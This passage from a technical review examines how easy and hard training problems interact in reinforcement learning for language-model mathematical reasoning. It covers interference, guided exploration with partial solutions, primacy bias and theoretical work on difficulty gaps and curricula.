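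A simplified calculation, which is not from *POPE*, shows how this could happen. Suppose a single number θ controls the model's success rate on a problem, with *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−θ)). An outcome reward pushes θ upwards with a strength equal to the slope of *p*, which is *p*(1 − *p*). The push is 0.21 for an easy problem with a 30% success rate, but only about 0.005, or 42 times weaker, for a hard one with a 0.5% success rate.

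If the two problems depended on separate parameters, the hard one would simply improve slowly. But a language model uses the same parameters for both, so each update for the easy problem also changes the model's behaviour on the hard one. Let *c* measure how far the changes that help one problem also help the other, from 1 (the same changes) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite changes). The total push on the hard problem is then

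$$p_h(1-p_h)+c\,p_e(1-p_e),$$

where *p*ₕ and *p*ₑ are the success rates on the hard and easy problems. With *c* = 0.1, the push is 0.005 + 0.021 = 0.026, so the hard problem improves about five times as fast as it would alone. With *c* = −0.1, the push is −0.016, so the model gets worse at it.

The easy problem affects the hard one less as the model masters it. When the model solves the easy problem 99% of the time, with *c* = −0.1, that problem contributes only −0.001. If the success rate on the hard problem is still 0.5%, it can start to rise again. But if it has fallen to 0.05%, the hard problem's own contribution is only 0.0005, too small to offset the easy problem's, and the success rate keeps falling. This would look like a plateau on the hard problems while the average reward rises.

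To isolate the effect, Qu and colleagues trained on just two problems at a time, one easy and one hard. They chose easy problems that were either related or unrelated to the hard one, measuring relatedness by the cosine similarity of the problems' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). The base model solved the related and unrelated easy problems at similar rates, so the comparison doesn't confuse relatedness with difficulty.

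The model quickly learned the easy problem in every case. When that problem was unrelated to the hard one, the model took much longer to learn the hard problem than when it trained on the hard problem alone. Qu and colleagues write in the main text that a related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, but in the caption to the same results they write that the model needed many more training steps than with the hard problem alone. The experiment therefore supports the claim that unrelated problems interfere more than related ones, but it is unclear whether a related one helps.

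Chance could also matter a great deal with a single hard problem, because learning begins only after the first success. If the success rate is one in 1,000 and each step has 8 rollouts, a quarter of runs would get their first success within 36 steps, while another quarter would still have none after 173. Distinguishing interference from luck would require repeated runs or many pairs of problems.

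*IsoCompute Playbook*, a study by Cheng, Xie and colleagues of how to allocate computing power in reinforcement learning, provides broader evidence of interference. The team, which includes several authors of *POPE*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on problems that it initially solved 30% to 60% of the time. By the end, the model had improved on the set as a whole but no longer solved some of the problems at all.

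Sampling more rollouts for each problem reduced this effect. Cheng and colleagues compared runs with the same total number of rollouts, but either 8 or 128 for each problem in a batch. The runs with 8 pushed accuracy towards perfect on a narrow subset of the hard problems and left many others unsolved. The runs with 128 spread the improvement more evenly and left fewer problems unsolved. Qu and colleagues used 8 rollouts per problem, so their mixtures may have suffered more interference than they would have with more rollouts per problem.

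### Interference or less practice?

Easy problems also take up training time. Qu and colleagues list one setting for their reinforcement learning runs, 1,000 steps with 8 rollouts per problem, and don't report giving the hard problems the same number of rollouts in each run. If each step draws evenly from the whole training set, adding 256 easy problems gives the hard ones half as many rollouts as they would get alone, and adding 1,000 gives them about a fifth as many. A model could then do worse on the hard set just because it practised those problems less.

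The training curves suggest that less practice doesn't fully explain the smaller mixture's result. Less practice should slow progress from the start, but with 256 easy problems the model improved faster at first and stalled later. Interference better explains the stalling.

The further drop in pass@1 to 2.2% with 1,000 easy problems is more ambiguous. Pass@16 on the hard set was 25.1%, about the same as the 23.8% with 256 easy problems, so the extra easy problems made successes much less frequent without reducing the share of hard problems the model could solve within 16 attempts. That 25.1% is close to the maximum possible with a pass@1 of 2.2%, which is about 30% and would require the same success rate on every problem. The model must therefore have had a small chance on many problems and a high chance on almost none. This pattern would be expected if the model had begun to solve many hard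 problems occasionally but had not had enough practice on them afterwards. Running this mixture for about five times as many steps would give the hard problems equal practice and show how much of the gap remains.

For the two-problem experiment, Qu and colleagues plot success against the number of rollouts used on the hard problem, and use the plot to show that their own method needs fewer such rollouts. They report no such comparison for the large mixtures.

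Cheng and colleagues tested models on new hard problems and found that replacing half of the hard training problems with easier ones did far less harm than adding easy ones did in *POPE*. Each of their training sets contained 5,000 problems. One consisted entirely of problems that the base model had failed in all 128 attempts, and another replaced half of these with problems it solved 30% to 60% of the time. The replacement lowered performance on hard validation problems by only about 2%, and it prevented most of the forgetting of easier problems that training on hard ones alone had caused. Scores on hard problems were low to begin with, though, so 2% may not be trivial.

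One likely reason is that Qu and colleagues measured accuracy on the problems they trained on. A model that trains repeatedly on the same 256 problems can learn a lot about them, and it loses much of that benefit when other problems take up training time. Performance on new problems depends less on how often the model has seen any one training problem.

Cheng and colleagues also replaced half of the easy problems in the mixture with very easy ones, which the base model solved 60% to 90% of the time. This lowered performance on easy and hard validation problems and didn't improve it on very easy ones. In both studies, adding problems the model already solved most of the time was worse than adding ones it solved about a third or half of the time.

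### Rewarding any success in the group

If too much of the training effort goes to problems the model can already solve, optimising pass@k directly might help. A problem that the model solves in most attempts already has a high pass@k, so solving it more reliably earns little extra reward. Qu and colleagues tried this with several values of *k* and found that the model solved fewer hard problems as *k* increased.

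The method they used gives each correct rollout in a group of *n* a reward of *k*/*n*. A wrong rollout gets partial credit, equal to

$$\frac{k}{n}\left[1-\binom{n-1-c}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n-1}{k-1}\right],$$

where *c* is the number of correct rollouts in the group. The bracket is the chance that *k* − 1 rollouts drawn from the rest of the group include a correct one, so a wrong rollout earns credit for belonging to a set that succeeds.

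If every rollout fails, *c* and the bracket are both 0, so no rollout gets any reward. Like ordinary GRPO, the method therefore provides no learning signal on the problems it was supposed to help with.

Qu and colleagues add that, even when a rare success occurs, the credit given to wrong rollouts narrows the reward gap between right and wrong ones. This depends on *k*. Suppose one rollout in a group of 8 is correct. With *k* = 8, every rollout gets a reward of 1, because a single success already makes pass@8 perfect, so the model learns nothing from the group. With *k* = 4, the correct rollout gets 0.5 and the others get 0.21. That gap of 0.29 is larger than the 0.125 gap with *k* = 1, because all the rewards grow with *k*. So the narrowing is a good explanation for the largest values of *k* but a poor one for middle values.

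Encouraging more varied output did no better. Qu and colleagues tried a bonus for higher entropy, and separately loosened a limit on how far one update can raise the probability of a rare successful rollout. Neither change made many more hard problems solvable, and both made entropy grow out of control, until the model chose tokens almost at random.

### Starting from part of a known solution

Qu and colleagues had more success with an easier version of each hard problem. Their method, privileged on-policy exploration, gives the model the problem along with the opening of a known solution and instructs it to continue from there. The solutions came from people or, for some problems, a stronger model. To choose the length, they test the base model with openings of several lengths and keep the shortest one that lets it succeed at least once. If none works, they use a random opening shorter than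 a quarter of the solution.

Training then uses equal numbers of guided and plain problems. On guided problems, the model writes the rest of the solution after the given opening and gets the usual outcome reward, but the update doesn't train it to reproduce the opening. At test time, it is given only the plain problem.

| Training set | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
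|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard and guided | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard, guided and 256 easy | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| Hard, guided and 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

Guidance raised pass@1 on the hard set only modestly when the training mix had no easy problems, but it raised pass@16 by almost 10 points. It had its biggest effect in the mixture with 1,000 easy problems, raising pass@1 from 2.2% to 14.0%. The model trained on that mixture with guidance kept the high AIME score that the easy problems had produced and had the best HMMT scores.

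The guided versions give the model more practice on the hard problems, which could account for some of the improvement. If problems are sampled evenly, about 34% of rollouts in the mixture with 1,000 easy problems would be on hard problems, guided or unguided, compared with 20% without the guided versions. But half of the rollouts would be on hard problems in the unguided mixture with 256 easy problems, and that model reached only 8.2%, so extra practice alone can't explain why guidance worked.

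Training the model to imitate the same solutions was much less effective. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the full solutions before reinforcement learning, it scored 2.0% on the hard set and 33.9% on AIME 2025, where the base model scored 48.1%. Fine-tuning on the short openings followed by the model's own successful completions gave 5.1% on the hard set. In their work on ExpRL, Xiang and colleagues found that imitating written solutions similarly hurt performance.

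### Why help on one version carries over to the other

According to Qu and colleagues, learning to finish a solution helps a model that has to start from nothing because guided and unguided reasoning overlap. When the model is given the start of a solution, it sometimes reaches the right answer, so it learns how to continue from promising points. Reasoning models also restate earlier steps, check them and go back to the beginning, so guided rollouts pass through points that the model could also have reached without guidance. An unguided attempt then needs only to reach one of these points, because the model has already learned what to do from there.

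To test this, they changed the instruction so that it told the model to use the partial solution without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it. If restating earlier steps creates the overlap, forbidding it should weaken the transfer. With the new instruction, the model solved more of the guided problems but fewer of the plain ones, as measured by pass@32. This fits the explanation well, because less of the improvement on guided problems carried over to plain ones.

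They also compared solutions to one problem, which asks for the smallest upper bound on a sum of fractions that holds for any positive numbers. The partial solution suggests bringing the sum close to its maximum with a sequence where each number is a small fixed multiple of the one before. After training with the original instruction, the model's unguided solution also looked for extreme sequences by making some numbers very small compared with others. After training with the silent instruction, it tried equal numbers and then some standard inequalities, but didn't get much further.

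A simpler mechanism could produce the same results. The update excludes the tokens of the supplied opening but includes any restatement the model writes itself. When a guided rollout restates the key idea and then succeeds, GRPO makes the model more likely to write that idea. The silent instruction removes this training signal, so it would weaken transfer even if returning to earlier steps had no other benefit. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by letting the model restate the opening but excluding the restated tokens from the update.

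### Other easier versions of the same problem

Guidance can come from the model's own rare successes instead of a person or a stronger model. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Reuse your FLOPs*, with a method called PrefixRL. They selected 1,000 problems that a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed in all 512 attempts, then kept sampling until they had one correct trace for each. They cut each trace at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and trained on the resulting openings and the plain problems in a ratio of three to one.

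PrefixRL raised pass@1 from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025 and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025. It reached the same accuracy on the training problems with half as much compute as the best alternative, fine-tuning on the correct traces and then running ordinary reinforcement learning. This comparison includes the compute used to find the traces. The method applies only to problems that some model has solved at least once, but trace openings from Qwen3-4B-Instruct worked about as well for Llama as Llama's own.

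Training on the openings alone also improved performance on the plain problems. Very long openings took more training to help, presumably because they leave little of the problem to solve. Setlur and colleagues doubt that the model simply joins its own beginnings to the endings it has learned. On one problem, more than half of the openings mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and about 90% of the model's continuations used it at first. During training, the model gradually switched to Dirichlet's theorem, which had appeared in under 2% of continuations. Its solutions to the plain problem changed in the same way, even though it never trained on that version. This suggests that the model uses enough of the same parameters for both versions that training on one changes its approach to the other. The evidence is limited to keyword counts on two problems.

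They also found that it matters whether the problems are related. In one experiment, the model trained on a hard problem while it could see a second problem and its solution. When the same general strategy could solve both problems, pass@4 reached 63% on the first and 60% on the second. Ordinary training on the first problem alone brought pass@4 on that problem to only 18% and helped little on the second. When the two problems were unrelated, seeing the second gave no advantage over ordinary training.

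*Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) makes a problem easier by changing the form of the question. A problem starts as multiple choice with four options, then has ten options, then shows the answer with some digits missing, and finally appears in its original form. It moves to the next form when the model gets at least half of its attempts right. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed each training problem in all 64 attempts.

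On hard problems of this kind, Qwen scored 10.1% after the full sequence and 6.4% after ordinary GRPO. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 8.6% and 0%, respectively. On AIME 2024, the full sequence raised Qwen's score from 46.9% to 51.7%, whereas ordinary GRPO on the hard problems reduced it to 31.9%. On AIME 2025, Qwen's score changed little, from 41.7% before the full sequence to 40.3% after.

A model can earn reward on multiple-choice questions by guessing. Before training, its accuracy with four options was 33.8%, when random guessing would give 25%. If the model either knew the answer or picked at random, about two-thirds of its correct answers would have been guesses, and training would have reinforced whatever reasoning came before them. This may be why the later forms matter. In a simpler experiment without the gradual sequence, the model scored 18.9% on the original problems after fine-tuning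 on successful answers to the partly hidden version, compared with 11.1% after fine-tuning on four-option answers.

Chen and colleagues also found that many never-solved problems were faulty because they lacked necessary information, referred to a missing figure, or had the wrong answer on record. GPT-5.4 judged a third of their initial 8,922 problems incomplete or unanswerable. They kept only the 958 for which GPT-5.4's most common answer over three attempts matched the recorded one, a filter that also excludes sound problems too difficult for GPT-5.4. Any collection built from a model's failures can have this fault, including the hard set in *POPE*. Faulty problems would lower the highest score any training method could reach on that set, but they wouldn't explain the differences between mixtures, which all contained the same 256 problems.

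Adding a partial solution to a hard problem, or making it multiple-choice, turns it into an easy problem in the sense that the model sometimes solves it. Unlike the easy problems in the failed mixtures, this version shares its answer and much of its reasoning with the hard problem. In the simplified calculation above, *c* is likely to be large and positive for such a pair, so the stronger push from the easy version helps the hard one.

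### What easy problems alone do to pass@k

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on easy and hard problems, so the two kinds of problem could not compete. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the MATH collection and discarded every problem the trained model still never solved. They sorted the rest into groups by that model's accuracy, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on each group. Pass@128 after 512 steps was as follows.

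| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on easy problems lowered pass@128 on all three benchmarks. Training on hard problems lowered it on Minerva and raised it slightly on the other two. The gain on MATH-500 was a single problem out of 500, and each configuration had only one run. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on hard problems left pass@128 below the base model's on two of the three benchmarks, though the drop was smaller than with training on all the problems. The evidence that easy problems reduce the range of problems a model can solve is therefore stronger than the evidence that hard ones expand it.

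Nguyen and colleagues attribute the pattern to primacy bias, a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first. They reproduced the pattern with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In its initial training, some digits were common and others rare. Reinforcement learning on the common digits reduced pass@k, while training on the rare ones raised it until the network began to forget the common ones.

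In language models, they found that reinforcement learning changes the network so little that a linear approximation around the base model closely predicts the trained model's output. The same approximation fails badly for supervised fine-tuning. If training mostly adjusts how a model uses features it already has, the model will improve first on problems that fit those features, and harder ones may need much longer training. When Nguyen and colleagues extended training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, pass@128 rose steadily on the problems the base model had never solved, but fell overall because the model was forgetting easier ones.

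This helps explain why easy problems can be useful in a mixture even if they don't help with hard ones. They preserve abilities that training on hard problems alone would erode, as Cheng and colleagues also found. The extrapolation hypothesis predicts a different benefit.

### Easy problems first, or alongside?

Qu and colleagues trained on easy and hard problems at the same time, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from training on easy problems first, as in *e3*. With separate stages, hard problems don't compete with easy ones within each update. The model could also start the second stage more likely to produce the first success that GRPO needs. In *POPE*, the faster early progress with the mixture containing 256 easy problems is a small sign that this could happen. The experiment also doesn't cover mixtures with intermediate difficulties, because the model solved the easy problems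 about 30% of the time and had never solved the hard ones.

Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that starting with easy problems may have a drawback. If the easy stage lowers pass@128, rare successes on hard problems could become even rarer, leaving the second stage with less to learn from. But they capped responses at 3,072 tokens, and Setlur and Kumar expect short caps to cause this kind of narrowing. The first stage in *e3* allowed 8,000 tokens and gave the second stage more successes to learn from. However, its harder problems were not ones the model had never solved, so *e3* doesn't settle the question either.

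Qu and colleagues report no model trained on the easy problems alone. Testing one on the 256 hard problems, with the same 32,000 tokens and several hundred attempts at each, would take fairly little compute. It would show whether practice on easy problems makes a first success more likely before the two kinds of problem can interfere with each other in training. If it does, a second stage of training on the hard problems, with as many rollouts as the hard-only run received, would show whether the advantage lasts.

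## How large can the gap between easy and hard training problems be?

Qu and colleagues' mixtures contained almost nothing between the easy problems and the ones the model never solved, which may be part of why the easy problems didn't help. Suppose difficulty depends only on length, and a model solves 30% of four-step problems because it gets each step right 74% of the time. It would then solve 9% of eight-step problems, 0.8% of 16-step problems and about six in a million 40-step problems. If it made eight rollouts per problem, more than half of the groups on eight-step problems would contain a success, but only about one in 21,000 would on 40-step problems.

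The gap need not be permanent. If practice raised the model's accuracy on four-step problems to 99%, it would get each step right 99.75% of the time and solve 90% of 40-step problems without having practised any. This works only if training on easy problems keeps improving the model after it has nearly mastered them, and if steps are no harder in long problems than in short ones. Three theoretical papers from 2026 examine such conditions, each for a simplified kind of problem.

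### Multiplication with and without the lengths in between

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, used GRPO to train two Qwen models to multiply pairs of numbers with the same number of digits. Each run lasted 1,000 steps and rewarded only exact answers.

The first experiments each trained a model on numbers of a single length. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps on three-digit or four-digit numbers, but scored zero throughout training on five-digit numbers. Qwen3-4B-Base learned from four-, five- or six-digit numbers, and each of these runs also improved its results on lengths up to nine digits. Accuracy fell sharply on much longer numbers.

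They then mixed several lengths in equal shares and in no particular order.

| Model | Digits in the narrow-gap mixture | Digits in the wide-gap mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6, 10 | 4, 10, 18 |

With narrow gaps, the models learned the lengths in order. Accuracy on each length began to rise soon after accuracy on the next shorter one, and the models reached nontrivial accuracy even on the longest problems. Huang and colleagues call this progression an implicit curriculum, because it appeared without anyone scheduling the problems. With wide gaps, accuracy on the second-shortest length rose only after a long plateau, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero for the whole run.

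The smaller model did better on nine-digit problems with the narrow-gap mixture, even though they made up only a seventh of it, compared with a third of the wide-gap mixture, so extra practice on them can't explain the result. The comparison for the larger model is weaker because the longest problems differ in length. Long multiplication of two 18-digit numbers takes 324 single-digit products, compared with 100 for two ten-digit numbers, and the model had the same limit of 8,192 tokens for each problem. It might have failed on the 18-digit problems whatever the gaps.

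### Why progress stalls between distant levels

To explain the plateaus, Huang and colleagues analysed a simpler task. The model receives a starting state and a list of *L* instructions, each of which changes the state, and must report the final state. The state might be the order of a set of cards, and each instruction a particular shuffle. There are *d* possible states, and the order of the instructions matters, so a correct final state is good evidence that the model followed the right steps.

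The model is a one-layer transformer that can already carry out any single instruction almost perfectly. It can't yet find the right instruction in the prompt, and at first it pays equal attention to all of them. Training changes only this lookup, using an outcome reward. The strength of the training signal from problems of length *L* is then proportional to

$$\Delta_L^{\,L}\,(1-\Delta_L),$$

where Δ_L is approximately the chance that the model gets a step right in a problem of that length. The first factor is close to zero while the model can't get through all *L* steps, and the second approaches zero once it hardly ever makes a mistake. The useful signal comes from lengths between these extremes.

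The problem lengths at which training can start depend on a constant *C*, which is determined by how cleanly the model carries out single instructions. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning alone can teach the model to solve problems of length *L* up to *C*. When *L* is above 2*C*, the initial training signal is exponentially small in *L*, and the model does no better than picking a state at random. Supervised training on every intermediate state avoids this problem because it can reward a correct step even when later steps are wrong.

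Short problems improve the same lookup that long problems need, but a longer list has more instructions competing for attention. If the right instruction gets *w* times as much weight as each of the others, its share of the attention is

$$a=\frac{w}{w+L-1},$$

and the chance of a wrong step is roughly *d* raised to the power 1 − *Ca*. Steps therefore become reliable only once *a* exceeds 1/*C*.

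Suppose there are 100 states, *C* is 4, and the shortest problems have four steps. Eight-step problems cross the threshold when *w* is about 2.3. The model then still gets about 3% of steps wrong in four-step problems, so those problems provide a useful signal. Forty-step problems don't cross the threshold until *w* reaches 13, when the error rate on four-step problems is 0.003%. By then the signal from the short problems is about 1,000 times weaker and the long ones have barely begun to provide any, so the model spends a long time with almost nothing to learn from.

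The main theorems concern an equal mixture of lengths in which each is *R* times the previous one, up to a maximum of *L*_max. They measure the wait between 99% accuracy at one length and 1% accuracy at the next. If *R* is very large (formally, if it grows with *d*), the wait is

$$\tilde\Theta\!\left(\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\right)d^{\,C-1},$$

where η is the learning rate and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. If *R* is a constant of at least 2, the wait is at most

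$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\right)d^{\,\frac{CR}{C+R}-1}.$$

With 100 states and *C* = 4, the power of *d* is a million for very large gaps. For constant ratios, it is about 5 when *R* is 2, 100 when *R* is 4 and 2,000 when *R* is 8. These figures leave out constants, so they show only how the bound grows. They suggest that the gap has no sharp limit, but that the wait gets much longer each time the gap widens. Once the next length reaches 1%, the model masters it quickly in either case.

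In the theory, every plateau eventually ends, but in the multiplication runs with wide gaps, accuracy on the longest numbers never rose above zero. One likely reason is that training in the theory follows the exact average gradient, so even a tiny signal adds up, while GRPO estimates the gradient from a limited number of rollouts. At an error rate of 0.003% per step, only about one 8-rollout group in 1,000 on four-step problems would contain a failure, and the rest would produce no update. A gap that takes a long time to cross in theory may therefore be impassable in a run of practical length.

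A small experiment on a one-layer model showed the same pattern. When trained on lengths of 5, 15 and 45, the model progressed from one length to the next, but when trained on lengths of 5 and 35, its accuracy at 35 stayed near zero. The instructions were additions on a 96-hour clock, whose order doesn't matter. This violates one of the theory's assumptions, though Huang and colleagues argue that the effect is mild at these lengths.

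### When the training set has no easy problems

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the model follows a chain of numbers to its end. The prompt lists the links of two separate chains, such as 4→9→2→7 and 5→1→8→3, in any order, and then gives a starting number. If the starting number is 9, the right answer is 7. The model writes one number at a time and stops when it reaches the end of either chain. A problem is easy if the starting number is near the end of its chain.

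The theory assumes a one-layer transformer that is slightly more likely to move forwards than backwards and sometimes jumps to the other chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues define the *s*-simplicity mass of a training set as the share of problems that start within *s* steps of the end. For chains of length *n*, they prove two results:

- **With easy problems.** Suppose a share *c* of the training problems start within a fixed number of steps of the end, and all the others start more than some fixed fraction of *n* away. After training time of order *n*²/(*c*ε²), every step the model takes is a forward one with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for any starting point, including ones that never appeared in training.
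- **Without easy problems.** If every training problem starts more than a fixed fraction of *n* from the end, the model's behaviour stays within ε of where it began until training time reaches ε²*e*^(κ*n*), where κ is a positive constant. The necessary training time therefore grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

The reason is that a model that jumps around is about equally likely to finish at either end. If *h* is the chance of at least one such jump and *S* is the success rate without any, the overall success rate is

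$$(1-h)\,S+\tfrac12 h.$$

Suppose the model has a 10% chance of jumping at each step and otherwise moves forwards. If it starts three steps from the end, it succeeds 86.5% of the time, and cutting the chance of a jump to 9% raises this to 87.7%. If it starts 100 steps away, it succeeds almost exactly 50% of the time, and the same improvement adds only 0.003 percentage points, so the reward hardly depends on whether the model has become better at following the chain.

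Training fails here even though half of the attempts on the hardest problems earn a reward. At that rate, nearly every group of 8 rollouts would contain both right and wrong ones. A developer who selected training problems by success rate would consider these ideal, even though the model would learn almost nothing from them.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the idea on language models with systems of equations such as *x*₃ = *x*₁ + *x*₉ + 1, where every value is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Each prompt has 15 variables in shuffled order. A problem's level depends on the longest chain of equations leading to the requested variable, and level 15 is the hardest. After 800 steps of GRPO, the models scored as follows on 1,000 level-15 problems.

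| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| All levels up to 15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| All levels up to 10 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Guessing would score 50% because every answer is 0 or 1, so the models trained only on the hardest problems learned almost nothing. The models trained only on levels up to 10 solved most of the hardest problems. This is strong evidence that skill transfers from easier to harder problems in a task with a uniform procedure. Greater variety in the training problems doesn't explain the result, since training Qwen on levels 5, 10 and 15 gave 96.8%, while training it on levels 13, 14 and 15 gave 52.9%.

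A second experiment used a small transformer pretrained on arithmetic problems with up to 10 operations. On problems with 20 operations, it scored 43% after training only on 20-operation problems, 85% after training on problems with 10 to 20 operations, and 79% after training on problems with 10 to 17. The paper calls these scores accuracy, but they are pass@128 on 197 problems, so they overstate how reliable the models were. The easiest training problems were also at the edge of what the model had seen in pretraining, so what counts as easy enough depends on the starting model.

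### Can the training problems be too easy?

Results on training with only easy problems conflict. In one experiment, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on chains of 12, always starting within four steps of the end. It then solved every test problem, including those that started 11 steps away. On the arithmetic tasks, however, they note that training on only very simple problems did not generalise to the hardest ones, though they give no scores.

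A language model may solve a problem with one or two equations by substituting the first value it sees, without learning to work out which equation comes next. The one-layer transformer has fewer ways to solve problems without learning the general procedure. This explanation would fit the earlier finding that practice on single skills does little for composite tasks. The success of training on levels up to 10 suggests that training problems can be much easier than the target problems, provided they are long enough to need the same procedure.

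The two theories also seem to disagree about gaps in difficulty. Ran-Milo and colleagues' positive theorem covers a training set with very easy problems, very hard ones and nothing in between, but Huang and colleagues expect training on such a mixture to stall.

The amount of irrelevant material in the prompt probably explains much of the difference. In the chain task, every prompt lists all the links of both chains, even when the answer is one step away. An easy problem therefore trains the model to pick the right link from as many alternatives as a hard one. In Huang and colleagues' task, a short problem has a short list, and the lookup becomes harder as the list grows. Multiplication resembles Huang and colleagues' task, because the working for a three-digit problem has far fewer digits to keep apart than the working for a nine-digit one. If this explanation is right, adding irrelevant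 material to easy problems might allow wider gaps, though neither paper tests that.

### Solving a long problem one block at a time

Easy problems can sometimes come from the hard problem itself. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that is competent on blocks of *B* steps but has to learn tasks of *T* steps. As in the card example, each step applies an instruction to the current state, but here the model doesn't know the exact rule for applying it.

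Suppose a task has ten blocks and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Ordinary reinforcement learning would need about 1,024 complete attempts, or 10,240 blocks of writing, for each success. With 20 blocks, it would need about a million complete attempts.

The proposed method avoids this by checking the state at the end of each block. The model attempts the first block until the checker confirms its final state, which takes two attempts on average. It then starts the second block from the confirmed state and continues in the same way. Ten blocks take about 20 attempts, and 20 blocks take about 40. The number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of blocks because a mistake in one block no longer forces the model to redo the correct blocks before it.

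This search finds the state at the end of each block, but the model still has to learn to solve the task without help. The method treats each block as a separate short problem and trains on it with ordinary reinforcement learning. It trains several models in turn, each concentrating on blocks that the earlier ones got wrong, and combines their answers by vote. The vote matters because errors add up across blocks. An error rate of 2.5% per block is enough to keep the failure rate on a ten-block task below 25%. The method then applies the combined model to one block after another, passing on the state each time, and repeats the voting on whole tasks to reduce the remaining error to ε.

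The theorem describes the starting model by its coverage, meaning how likely it is to produce a correct solution. On every possible block, it must reach the right final state with probability at least 1/*C*_ans, and get every step right with probability at least 1/*C*_seq. Let *D* measure the complexity of the set of rules the model might learn. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of calls to the checker is then at most

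$$\frac{D}{\varepsilon}+\frac{T}{B}\,D\,C_{\text{ans}}+D\,C_{\text{seq}}.$$

Direct training on the full task needs about *D*/ε times the inverse of the chance of a completely correct solution. That inverse can be as large as *C*_seq raised to the number of blocks, *T*/*B*. With the curriculum, the requirement grows only in proportion to the number of blocks.

This saving depends on strong assumptions. The rule must be deterministic and the same at every step, and the current state must contain everything needed to continue. The trained model must also use only the current state, which rules out ordinary transformers that attend to all the earlier text. The checker must be able to judge the state at any block boundary. Rajaraman and colleagues call it an outcome verifier, but it provides much more help than checking only the final answer. They report no experiments, so it is unclear how well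 the method would work with a language model.

### Competition mathematics has no standard step

Multiplication comes fairly close to these assumptions. A program can check the running total after each partial product, and that total and the remaining digits are enough to continue. A contest problem usually has no such list of intermediate states, and its answer key usually contains only the final number. A checker could confirm that a lemma is true, but the lemma might still not help solve the problem.

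Kordi and colleagues' MATH results suggest that hard contest problems differ from easy ones in more than the number of steps. A hard problem may depend on a theorem that the model rarely uses, or on noticing that a geometry question becomes simple after a change of coordinates. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that harder problems may need rarer skills and appear in very different contexts, and that their theory doesn't cover planning or search. The theory therefore leaves out much of the proposing and revising that the extrapolation hypothesis relies on.

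This makes it hard to build a smooth ladder of contest problems. A developer can sort problems by success rate and include some at 30%, 10%, 3% and 1%, but a geometry problem at 10% may not help the model solve a number theory problem at 3%. In all three theories, neighbouring levels use the same basic operation, so progress on one carries over to the next. Success rates alone don't show whether two problems are related this way.

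The theories can explain only part of what Qu and colleagues found when they added easy problems to a hard set. A wide gap could explain the plateau, but not why the model did worse than when it trained on the hard problems alone. In these theories, easy and hard problems improve a shared skill, and training on one never makes the model worse at the other, so they leave out the interference that Qu and colleagues propose. The theories also suggest that training on hard problems alone would fail, but it worked best for Qu and colleagues' hard set, on which the model already succeeded occasionally.

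The category "never solved" is unstable. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined problems that earlier work had described as producing occasional successes but very little learning, and found that these labels were much less stable than they seemed. Performance on the problems did improve, at roughly a third of the rate for learnable ones. A training set that appears to have a gap may therefore contain some intermediate problems that went undetected because the model made too few attempts at them.

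In practice, dropping the hardest problems often works well. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sorted mathematics problems into easy, medium and hard using 8 rollouts. Training on the easy and medium problems together gave the best results, ahead of the full set. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) says its developers could usually trace a plateau to problems that were too easy, problems that were effectively impossible with the available rollouts, or faults in the checker or data. They alternated between training and refiltering the problems, so the selection could change as the model improved. These choices make good use of compute, but they don't show that training on medium problems eventually makes the discarded ones solvable.

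Building the intermediate problems from the hard ones is a more direct way to make sure they are related. *Cog-DRIFT*, by Chen and colleagues, does this by rewording the hard questions, and Qu and colleagues do it by supplying partial solutions. Each hard problem then has its own intermediate problems, so the developer doesn't have to guess which other problems would prepare the model for it.

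## Can reasoning be reorganised so that it keeps improving far beyond the training length?

Reasoning Cache, which Wu and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, splits a long piece of reasoning into rounds. In each round the model reasons about the problem, writes a short summary, discards the reasoning and starts again from the summary. No round is longer than the rollouts used in training, but there can be any number of rounds. With a training budget of 16,000 tokens, a model with 4 billion parameters went from about 40% on the November 2025 HMMT contest to nearly 70% with 512,000 tokens at test time.

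### Reasoning in rounds

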